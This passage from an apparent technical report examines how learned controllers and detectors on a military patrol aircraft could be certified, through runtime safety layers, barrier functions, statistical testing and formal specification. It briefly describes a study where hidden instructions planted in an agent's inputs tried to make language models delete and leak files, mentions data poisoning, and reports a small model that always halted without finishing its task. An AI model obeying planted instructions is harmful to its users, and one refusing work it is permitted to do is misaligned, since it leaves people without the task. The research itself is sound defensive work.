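The usual name for such a layer is runtime assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the basic pattern in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. On the patrol aircraft it would repeat the following steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and works out whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft inside its area if the command went ahead for one more cycle.
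3. If so, the command passes through. If not, a switch discards it and connects the backup.
4. The backup flies the aircraft until it is well inside the area, and the switch then reconnects the learned controller.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. The monitor has to check whether the backup can still keep the aircraft inside the boundary, not just whether the aircraft has crossed it. If an aircraft is 10 metres inside the boundary and heading out at 50 metres per second, no backup can stop it in time.

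The standards body ASTM has a practice, F3269, for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite its 2017 edition as an industry endorsement of the approach. Researchers now apply the approach to newer kinds of model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a design in which every action must pass a Simplex boundary before it reaches the physical system.

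A safety layer is attractive because it could make the aircraft far more reliable than its learned controller. Suppose the controller heads for the boundary once in 100 flying hours, and the safety layer fails once in a million such cases. The aircraft would then cross the boundary about once in 100 million hours, even though the controller alone is far too unreliable to certify.

The layer also makes retraining easier. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, point out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on board have to change within days or hours. If the containment argument depends only on the monitor, the switch and the backup, engineers can replace the network overnight without having to redo the argument. They should still count how often the backup takes over. If a new version triggers it ten times as often, the expected rate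 of crossings also rises tenfold, and something is probably wrong with the new version.

### Where to put the switch

In level flight at speed $v$ and bank angle $\varphi$, an aircraft turns in a circle of radius

$$R=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}=\frac{50^2}{9.81\times 1}\approx 255\ \text{metres}$$

at 50 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the aircraft is flying straight at the boundary when the backup starts its turn, it comes 255 metres closer before it is flying parallel. A one-second delay before the turn takes full effect adds 50 metres, and an allowance for navigation error adds 30. In still air, the switch must therefore act at least 335 metres inside the limit.

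The containment claim also covers winds of up to 15 metres per second. With that wind behind it, the aircraft covers 65 metres during the delay and about 385 during the turn, so the switch has to act about 480 metres inside the limit. The backup can't just hold the bank afterwards, because each full circle takes 32 seconds, and in that time the wind would carry the aircraft almost half a kilometre. A verified backup needs a holding pattern fixed relative to the ground, and eventually a safe way home.

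### Control barrier functions

A fixed switching distance wastes space, because it assumes that the aircraft is always flying straight at the boundary. If the aircraft's track makes an angle $\theta$ with the boundary, a full turn away brings it only $R(1-\cos\theta)$ closer. Engineers can build this into a function of the aircraft's state,

$$h=d-m-R(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $m$ is the allowance for delay and navigation error. As long as $h$ is not negative, the backup can still save the aircraft.

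In still air $m$ is 130 metres, with 30 for navigation and 100 for the delay. The delay adds more than it did under the fixed rule because the learned controller might turn towards the boundary during that second. An aircraft flying parallel to the boundary can come within 130 metres of it, compared with 335 under the fixed rule. One flying straight at the boundary must be in a full turn by the time it is 385 metres away.

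A function like $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state where $h\ge0$, at least one available command satisfies

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. It implies $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts out positive never becomes negative. For the patrol aircraft a suitable command always exists, because a full turn away from the boundary holds $h$ constant.

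A filter based on this inequality doesn't have to discard the learned controller's command. It can choose the closest command that satisfies the inequality. If $\omega$ is the rate of turn away from the boundary, then $\dot h=(R\omega-v)\sin\theta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second and the aircraft flying straight at the boundary, the filter requires the following:

| Distance to the boundary | Margin $h$ | Slowest turn allowed |
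|---|---|---|
| 885 metres | 500 metres | None required |
| 635 metres | 250 metres | 5.6 degrees per second |
| 385 metres | 0 | 11.2 degrees per second, a full turn |

The correction starts gently and reaches full strength only at the last safe point. But it works only if the equations of motion are right. The turn radius is 255 metres at 50 metres per second and about 308 metres at 55, so a filter designed for 50 would act too late at 55.

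### A false position

Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite signals that place the aircraft 500 metres further inside its area than it is. When the monitor reads 335 metres inside the line, the aircraft is already 165 metres outside. The delay and the turn carry it another 305 metres, so in still air it ends up 470 metres over the line, in the airline route or the neighbour's airspace. The monitor, the switch and the backup have all worked as their designers proved they would, but the proof assumed a navigation error of at most 30 metres, and the false signals caused an error of 500 metres.

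Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement without satellites, would expose a sudden 500-metre jump in the reported position. A shift of half a metre per second is harder to catch because it can look like the ordinary drift of cheap inertial sensors, yet after 17 minutes it puts the reported position 500 metres off. The certificate therefore needs separate evidence of how the navigation system performs under attack.

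### Evidence from fighters

Since 2014, US fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, for instance because the pilot has fainted. It protects against mistakes by the pilot, not by a network. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. According to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), the system assesses the danger from the aircraft's speed, its heading and terrain data. It first alerts the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't respond, changes the aircraft's altitude itself.

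The switching rule deliberately makes the system take over late. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when it has to, so that it doesn't interfere when pilots fly low on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early case in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation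 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

This is strong evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller. But the manufacturer and the air force have an interest in the system's success, and a count of saves doesn't measure how often it intervened needlessly or too late. The problem Auto GCAS solves is also unusually easy, because terrain is fixed and can be mapped in advance, and climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe.

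Learned controllers have also flown a fighter, the US Air Force's X-62A, which is an F-16 modified for experiments. It first flew under their control in December 2022, and in 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The flights show that a learned controller can handle demanding manoeuvres, but safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take over, so the flights are weak evidence that an aircraft would be safe with only software to fall back on.

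### A filter that reports when its guarantee applies

Two designs from 2026 address the question of what such a layer can promise. Neither is for aircraft. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, work on computer networks, where data waits in queues. At each step any program, learned or not, may propose how to share out a link's capacity. A filter then adjusts the proposal to satisfy

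$$q+\bar A-s\le Q_{\max},$$

where $q$ is the amount of data waiting, $\bar A$ is the most that can arrive during the step, $s$ is the amount removed, and $Q_{\max}$ is the limit on the queue. It is a barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. If 80 kilobytes are waiting, up to 30 may arrive and the limit is 100, the filter has to remove at least 10. If the hardware might deliver only 80 percent of the service requested, the filter requests 12.5.

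The filter sends out every action with a status flag. CERTIFIED means that the action satisfies all the constraints. INFEASIBLE means that no action does, so the filter uses a fallback and reports how far the fallback violates the constraints. Other flags mark a missing limit on arrivals or a missing bound on the queue. The guarantee covers only CERTIFIED steps, and it assumes that arrivals stay within the declared limit, that the bound on the current queue is correct, and that the hardware delivers at least the stated share of the service. It also depends on the software that translates the settings into constraints and solves them, which Bilal and colleagues haven't verified. They evaluated the design in simulation and leave tests on real network hardware for later.

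A flag like this would suit the patrol aircraft. If the navigation system reported an uncertainty above 30 metres, the flag would drop and the crew would know that the containment guarantee had lapsed. Logging the flag would also show investigators when the guarantee had applied. But the flag only reveals a missing bound. If the bound is present but wrong, as in the spoofing example, the flag still reads CERTIFIED while the aircraft leaves its area.

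### A bound that holds for any controller

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a safety filter for language models that act by calling software tools. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the model has permission to change files. The filter lists the actions it permits in each situation, always including HALT, which hands control to a person.

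The method then assumes the worst possible controller. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within $k$ steps from situation $s$. Harm that has already happened counts as 1 and a halted task counts as 0. For every other situation,

$$V_k(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the permitted actions and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the most dangerous values that the data can't rule out. If an action has too little data behind it, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on the list of possible ones. The resulting bound holds, with a chosen confidence over the draw of the logs, for every controller that stays within the filter.

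Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system, using logs from a competent program that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk and permitted every action, and an adversarial controller caused harm in every trial. Their filter blocked the dangerous actions while forbidding only 4.2 percent of the available choices. They then ran seven controllers behind the filter, six of them language models, and in some episodes planted a hidden instruction to delete and leak files. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, whereas without the filter the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of its episodes. One small model succeeded more often with the filter, 38.7 percent of the time instead of 3.3 percent, because a blocked action made it go back and get the confirmation it had skipped.

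The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and the patrol aircraft would strain several of them:

| Assumption | In the file system | On the patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen facts settle the odds of what happens next | Tests on the logs found no violation | Position, speed, heading and wind don't reduce to a few yes-or-no facts |
| Harm is permanent | The data is gone | A crossing counts even if the aircraft returns |
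| A safe stop is always available | The model hands over to a person | The aircraft has to keep flying, so a verified holding pattern would have to serve |
| The environment responds the same way to every controller | A file disappears whoever deletes it | True of air, but not of an enemy who learns a controller's habits |
| Engineers have listed every possible outcome of each action | The tools have few outcomes | An unforeseen fault or weapon may be missing from the list |

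Small violations of the first assumption add up. If earlier events can shift the probabilities by $\eta$, measured as the sum of the absolute changes over all outcomes, the bound rises by up to $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps. With 10 steps and $\eta$ at 0.01, the increase could reach 5 percentage points, which is the entire risk budget in the file-system experiment.

### When the guard needs a network to see

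Bloomfield and Rushby use a geofenced aircraft as their example of a system that engineers can guard with confidence, because conventional navigation can check the boundary and conventional guidance can enforce it. But if jamming forces the patrol aircraft to find its position by having a network match camera images to a map, the monitor depends on another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system unassuredly guarded. Even if the guard's logic is perfect, the information it checks may be wrong.

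They illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, as an unspecified object, as a bicycle and as unknown, and never predicted her path. A guard that relied on that software to check planned manoeuvres would have had no predicted path to check them against.

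A second, independently built perception system helps, but engineers can't just multiply the failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and a scene that is hard for one is often hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it away from unsafe conditions, and a simple shutdown system carries the guarantee. The patrol aircraft could use learned perception in a middle layer that avoids the boundary early and smoothly. The conventional guard would still enforce the limit but would rarely have to act.

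### Targets and halting

It isn't clear what a backup for the detector should do, because suppressing a doubtful report can be as deadly as passing it on. Sending the image to an analyst is reasonable only when there is time to look at it. A better automatic guard would have to determine whether the object is a military vehicle, and a program able to do that could replace the detector.

Some limits on the use of force don't depend on recognising the target. A conventional program can block fire on the coordinates of a hospital, or block all fire until a named person has approved it. Such a layer can support the authorisation claim and restrict where weapons are used, but a claimed detection rate of 90 percent needs other evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in general, describing runtime assurance as a necessary layer of validation that doesn't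 replace other evidence.

Halting can also keep the system from completing its task. Baheri and Wei point out that a filter that permits nothing except HALT meets any risk budget, and they call it "safe and useless". The smallest language model in their tests came close to this. At its most predictable setting, it halted safely every time and never completed the task.

An enemy can exploit a cautious safety monitor. If smugglers make the patrol aircraft appear closer to the boundary than it is, the monitor turns it away from ground it should be watching, so the patrol fails even though the containment claim still holds. A certificate for the safety layer should therefore limit how often the layer intervenes needlessly, as well as how often it fails to act.

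### DARPA's alternative

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, objects to safeguards added from outside. The page for its *CLARA* research programme says the industry usually tacks automated reasoning onto a large language model or another learned system, which it calls "an importantly limited way of providing assurance". Grosof (2026), who manages the programme, says in his slides for prospective bidders, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, that guardrails on targeting should be built into models. He gives the example of a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus.

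CLARA would put logical rules inside the learning process. Grosof points to DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains neural networks and probabilistic rules together. In a standard demonstration, networks read two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The system learns from the correct sums alone, because the error in a sum passes back through the rule to the networks. CLARA's teams must build systems that automatically prove each conclusion in steps people can follow and make no more errors than the best existing methods. The time to reach a conclusion may grow polynomially with the amount of knowledge involved, but not exponentially.

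This could make a targeting system's reasoning much easier to inspect. A lawyer could see which rules and facts the system had used to recommend a strike. But the proof would rely on the networks' outputs. If they misclassified a school bus as a lorry, the system could correctly derive from those outputs that no school bus was nearby. One bidder asked how probable it should be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus is allowed within an attack target. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) says the programme will attach probabilities to its conclusions, along with information about how reliable those probabilities are, but it doesn't give a threshold, and logic can't supply one.

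The objection is also weaker against the patrol aircraft's boundary guard than against a language model that consults an outside reasoning tool. DARPA says that in a tacked-on arrangement, a learned model often sends requests to such a tool. The model can presumably misstate the problem or ignore the answer. The boundary guard checks every command without needing a request, and because it is separate from the network, engineers can verify it once and keep it when the network changes. Rules inside the model would be more useful for decisions such as targeting, where an outside guard has too little information. CLARA is still exploratory. Proposals were due on 17 April 2026, and each award is limited to $2 million over two years.

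## How much can testing establish, and for which conditions?

Evidence that the patrol aircraft's detector finds 90 percent of vehicles has to come mostly from trials, because neither a Lipschitz bound nor a safety layer can show this. An ordinary trial can establish a rate of 90 percent, but no trial of reasonable length can establish failure rates as low as aviation expects of flight-critical software. A trial's result applies only to conditions like those in which it was run.

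### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the detector finds 300 vehicles out of 300, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent. To support a miss rate below one in ten thousand, it would have to find 30,000 out of 30,000. For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

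The detection claim is much more modest. Finding 29 vehicles in a row would support a detection rate of at least 90 percent, because a detector with a lower rate would do that less than one time in twenty. But real detectors miss some vehicles, and a trial of 100 vehicles supports the claim only if the detector misses at most four. A detector whose true rate is 92 percent would pass such a trial about one time in eleven. Testers would need roughly 1,300 vehicles to give that detector an 80 percent chance of passing.

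Those vehicles must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 300 images of one lorry in ten seconds, and a detector that recognises the lorry in the first image will probably recognise it in the rest. Suppose a trial has ten images of each of 30 lorries, and the detector finds each lorry in all ten images or in none. The trial then has only 30 independent results. If the detector misses none of the lorries, the trial supports a miss rate below about 10 percent, instead of the 1 percent that 300 independent results would support.

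### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 had already argued against relying on testing alone, an argument Bloomfield and Rushby apply to airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure.

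Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to remove bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

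The other shortcut, running the tests faster than real time, works for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from more than a million years to about 16 months. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save. The detector falls in between. A computer can process recorded images quickly, but each image has to show something new, and someone has to identify what it shows.

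Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the general formula behind the even chance that Bloomfield and Rushby mention. With no other knowledge of the system, $t_0$ hours without failure give it a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. For a 95 percent chance of completing a ten-hour patrol, the aircraft needs 190 failure-free hours, which is easy. For the same chance of 100,000 failure-free hours across a fleet, it needs 1.9 million.

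Testing a command and control system brought diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. This risk is even greater when a model is retrained.

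An armed force could reasonably accept a less demanding safety target than an airline. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy also adds faults. If the authority accepted one boundary crossing in 100,000 flying hours, testers would need 300,000 hours without a crossing. Twenty aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could complete those hours in five years, but by then the engineers would probably have replaced the controller many times.

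### Using what assessors already know

These calculations assume no knowledge of the system before testing, but assessors usually have some. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$". The method then considers every probability distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one least favourable to the system.

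*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The cars would ordinarily have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If assessors are already 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If assessors are only 10 percent confident of this, the method requires 476 million.

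For a clean record, the theorem behind these figures reduces to approximately

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and $p$ is the larger rate that the test has to rule out. Suppose engineers designed the patrol aircraft's boundary guard to fail at most once in a million approaches to the boundary, and the authority wants evidence that it fails at most once in 10,000.

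| Prior confidence that the guard meets its design goal | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| None stated (the $3/n$ rule) | 30,000 |
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row requires no tests because the assessor is already 95 percent confident before testing. The result therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the prior. High confidence may be reasonable for the guard, a small program that engineers have verified, but it's much harder to justify for the detector. No clean record, however long, can support a rate below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor claimed no knowledge of lower rates.

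Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of strong priors based on a manufacturer's reputation. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 11/12, or about 92 percent, which would be enough to shorten the guard's test considerably. But the earlier projects count as successes only if someone showed that they met their targets, and testing could not have shown this for targets near one in a billion.

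The method also usually assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can greatly affect the result.

Failures during the test can be even more damaging. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor assumes a minimum only for the two failure rates combined, one failure of known type reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. This happens because the assessor's beliefs still allow that a good monitor might almost never fail in that way, so seeing such a failure suggests that the monitor is bad. If the assessor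 can justify a separate minimum for each type, a finite number of further successes restores the confidence.

Records that combine the two types of failure avoid this collapse, but they can make a dangerous system look acceptable. A trial log for the patrol aircraft's detector should therefore record missed vehicles and false reports separately.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can have a model give several answers when it is unsure, instead of measuring how often it is wrong. Conformal prediction, which Hirano and Tsukamoto used to bound a flight model's errors, can also produce these lists of answers and limit how often they omit the right one. Suppose the detector also classifies vehicles as lorries, tractors or armoured vehicles, giving a probability for each class, and the authority will tolerate a 5 percent error rate.

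1. Testers collect 199 labelled images that the detector hasn't trained on.
2. For each image, they compute a score: one minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A high score means that the detector did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 190th lowest as the threshold. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, the detector lists every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

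If a new image gets 80 percent for "lorry" and 15 percent for "tractor", the list contains only "lorry". If the scores are 50 and 40 percent, the list contains both labels, and the image goes to an analyst.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The detector leaves out the correct label only if the score lands in the top ten places, which has a probability of 5 percent. This guarantee holds for any detector, however poor, but a poor one will list several labels for most images.

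It assumes only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images recorded in June and January aren't exchangeable if snow changes the scores. Images of ordinary traffic and images of smugglers who have studied the detector aren't exchangeable either.

The 5 percent limit is also an average over all vehicles. If one vehicle in fifty is armoured, a detector that mislabels every armoured vehicle but no others has an error rate of only 2 percent. An authority that cares about armoured vehicles should therefore require a separate threshold and a separate set of test images for them.

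### Why the system must also be required to act

Just as a safety filter that always halts meets any risk budget, a detector that sends every image to an analyst satisfies any limit on automatic errors. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, proposes certifying a minimum rate of action along with the maximum error. Let $A$ be the share of all cases in which the system acts, and $R$ the share in which it acts and is wrong. If $R$ is at most 5 percent and $A$ is at least 80 percent, then

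$$\text{handled correctly}=A-R\ge 0.75,\qquad \text{wrong when acting}=\frac{R}{A}\le\frac{0.05}{0.80}=6.25\%.$$

Without the second requirement, a system could act in 5 percent of cases, be wrong every time, and still meet the error limit.

Testers can check the action rate without knowing the right answer for each image. If the detector acts on 84 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen images, a standard inequality gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate is at least 80 percent, but this applies to the mission only if the images resemble those the detector will see there.

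Li describes how vaguer answers can also lower the error figure without improving the model. Suppose the detector's first guess is wrong for 12 vehicles in 100. It might report four of those wrongly, send six to an analyst, and label the last two "military vehicle" instead of naming the type. If the authority accepts the vaguer label, the official error rate is 4 percent, although the detector is no better at telling vehicles apart. A certificate therefore has to specify how detailed a correct answer must be.

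Li tested the approach on six language models that sorted network intrusion alerts by type of attack, using three data sets and four error limits, for a total of 72 combinations. In 65 of them, the error stayed within the limit on all five random divisions of the data. On average, the models handled 83 percent of alerts correctly without a person. These results are encouraging, but Li drew the calibration and test alerts from the same data sets, which nearly guaranteed exchangeability, whereas a military system would have no such assurance.

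### New places, seasons and cameras

The closest evidence for the patrol aircraft comes from *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). Some of the team work at the US Army's research laboratory. Differences in roads, buildings, lighting and camera angle make detectors trained in one region less accurate in another. Fang and colleagues used generative AI to create labelled training images resembling the new region. This raised a standard accuracy score by 4 to 23 percent compared with training on the original region alone. An authority can't use that figure to work out how much accuracy the detector lost in the new region, because it measures only the improvement from adapting.

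It's also hard to find out why a detector gets worse. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing collections of aerial images can't be used to separate the causes systematically, because place, date and other conditions vary together.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) avoids this problem by rendering the same artificial scenes in clear and bad weather. The detectors look for drones, not vehicles, but the comparison isolates the effect of weather. Snow lowered mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false reports, by 8.2 percentage points. When the detector also had to locate the drone accurately, the loss was 12.2 points. Bad weather seemed mainly to make the detectors miss drones rather than produce false reports. For the patrol aircraft, this would be the worse failure, because a crew would notice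 many false reports but might assume an empty screen meant there were no vehicles on the road.

Changing the camera can reduce a detector's performance much more. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on thermal images from collections they hadn't trained on. The average score was 0.705 out of 1 on the easiest collection and 0.027 on the hardest. Yet on one collection, a detector trained elsewhere scored 0.764, while one trained on images from that collection scored 0.625. An authority therefore can't predict a detector's performance from the origin of its training images alone, and has to test it with the camera it will use.

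Detectors trained on photographs taken from the ground also lose much of their performance when used on aerial images. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports losses of 50 percent for one detector and 30 percent for another. Both are old designs, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a current detector would lose.

Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some evidence over to a new place or a new version. Suppose the boundary guard has passed 30,000 approaches without failure, and engineers then revise it. As before, the assessor was 90 percent confident at the outset that the old guard met its design goal, and is also 90 percent confident that the new guard is no worse. The formula in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* then requires about 9,500 further approaches without failure, compared with 15,700 if the old guard had no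 record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and holds that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Unlike snow, an enemy can deliberately deceive the detector, either by hiding vehicles under a net that defeats it or by setting out decoys. Suppose ten real lorries cross the border and the detector finds nine. Smugglers also park 40 plywood lorries in the fields, and the detector reports 20 of them. Its detection rate is still 90 percent, but only 9 of its 29 reports are about real lorries. A trial without decoys would not have revealed this problem.

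Testers could try to cover every combination of conditions separately. Ten kinds of terrain, four seasons, three cameras and five kinds of camouflage make 600 combinations, which would require 17,400 vehicles at 29 each. But with so many tests, the system could pass some by luck. To be 95 percent confident about all 600 combinations at once, testers would need 90 vehicles for each, or 54,000 in total, and the system could not miss any. Even then, the trial would not cover a new kind of camouflage that the enemy introduced later.

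Attacks by a skilled team are better evidence here than a certified radius, which doesn't cover changes as large as a new camouflage net or a decoy. If a skilled team with the detector's weights and a month to work couldn't push the detection rate below 80 percent, an authority would have useful evidence of how the detector would perform against enemies with similar skill and resources, though a cleverer team might still succeed.

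DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda from June 2026, treats measuring resistance to attack as an unsolved problem. It calls for agreed categories of attack, common measures of performance against an enemy who adapts, and benchmarks credible enough to support certification. It also calls for defences against poisoned training data, because even a very small number of planted files can create a hidden weakness.

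The agenda favours systems that keep learning during a mission, on the grounds that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would undermine certification by testing, because a detector that learns from each day's video is soon no longer the version that was tested. An enemy can also influence what it learns by choosing what to drive past the camera. DARPA lists this manipulation among the problems to solve, including how to distinguish a harmless change in the data from a deliberate one.

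### What mathematics might add

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, might let assessors rely on fewer tests. If researchers could show that the detector recognises lorries by their shape and not by the dust behind them, an assessor would have reason to expect it to work on wet roads. DARPA's agenda notes that many current methods show only that a feature correlated with a decision. It asks for testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. It also warns that automatically generated explanations can be fluent but wrong, which would give assessors false confidence.

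A separate DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), pursues guarantees for generative models. According to the programme's page, *AIQ*, researchers will test whether mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee which capabilities a system has and when they will or won't appear. They want guarantees because current evaluations resemble quizzes, and a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. A theorem could in principle cover every possible wording, most of which a test has to leave out.

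Some of the programme's teams are developing theories that predict, with formal guarantees, what transformer models will output. Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract, is building a toolkit called MAGNET to check those predictions on full-scale models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) lists only one product, a workshop paper on evaluation cards, which record the claims and constraints that an evaluation covers. Neither DARPA's page nor Kitware's reports a guarantee for any model, so the hypothesis remains unproven.

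If a theory predicts that a model fails less than once in 10,000 questions, Kitware would need 30,000 correct answers in a row to support that prediction from tests alone. It would need far fewer answers to show that a theory is badly wrong. MAGNET will therefore be better at rejecting bad theories than at confirming good ones, so an authority would still have to examine the proofs.

### What an authority can certify from tests

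For the patrol aircraft, a defensible statement might read as follows:

> Detector version 4.2, with the listed camera, finds at least 90 percent of vehicles of the listed types in daylight over open farmland between May and September, with 95 percent confidence. The trials included two kinds of camouflage net and no decoys.

The last sentence is as important as the first, because it shows a commander which enemy tactics nobody has tested. The statement shouldn't extend to winter, to version 4.3 or to an enemy with better nets. It also can't guarantee 90 percent on a particular day, since the trials measured an average.

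Checks during flight can reveal that some of these conditions no longer hold:

| Check | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare light, altitude and camera settings with those in the trials | Dusk, a replaced camera | A new net in good light |
| Count the images that the detector sends to analysts | Unfamiliar scenes that make it unsure | Errors it makes with high confidence |
| Drive a known vehicle through the camera's view | Snow or a dirty lens | Tricks that only the enemy uses |
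| Compare reports with a second sensor, such as radar | Plywood decoys | Decoys built to fool both sensors |
| Have people review a random sample of images | Common mistakes | Rare ones |

Some of these checks work quickly. Suppose the detector sent 20 percent of images to analysts during the trials, and on one flight it sends 60 out of 200. If the images are independent, a count that high would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the crew should assume something has changed. Similarly, a detector that really finds 90 percent of vehicles would miss a known vehicle three times in a row only one time in a thousand.

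Reviewing random images is a much weaker test on a quiet border. If one vehicle passes every five hours and stays in view for 30 seconds, only one image in 600 contains a vehicle. A random sample of 300 images would contain no vehicle about 60 percent of the time, so a detector that had stopped working completely would usually pass the review. The crew could test the detector better by driving a known vehicle past the camera.

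## Can military requirements be written as mathematical properties?

Only some military requirements can be written as mathematical properties. Before engineers can prove that a system meets a requirement, they need a formal specification, a statement that is definitely true or false of each possible run of the system. "Stay inside this area" translates almost word for word into mathematics, but "Don't attack civilians" doesn't, because nobody can define a civilian in terms of what a camera measures.

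### From "stay inside" to "proportionate"

The containment claim is the easy case. Let $p(t)$ be the patrol aircraft's position at time $t$, $S$ the permitted area, and $T$ the length of the flight. The requirement is

$$p(t)\in S\quad\text{for every } t\in[0,T],\ \text{every allowed wind and every allowed position error.}$$

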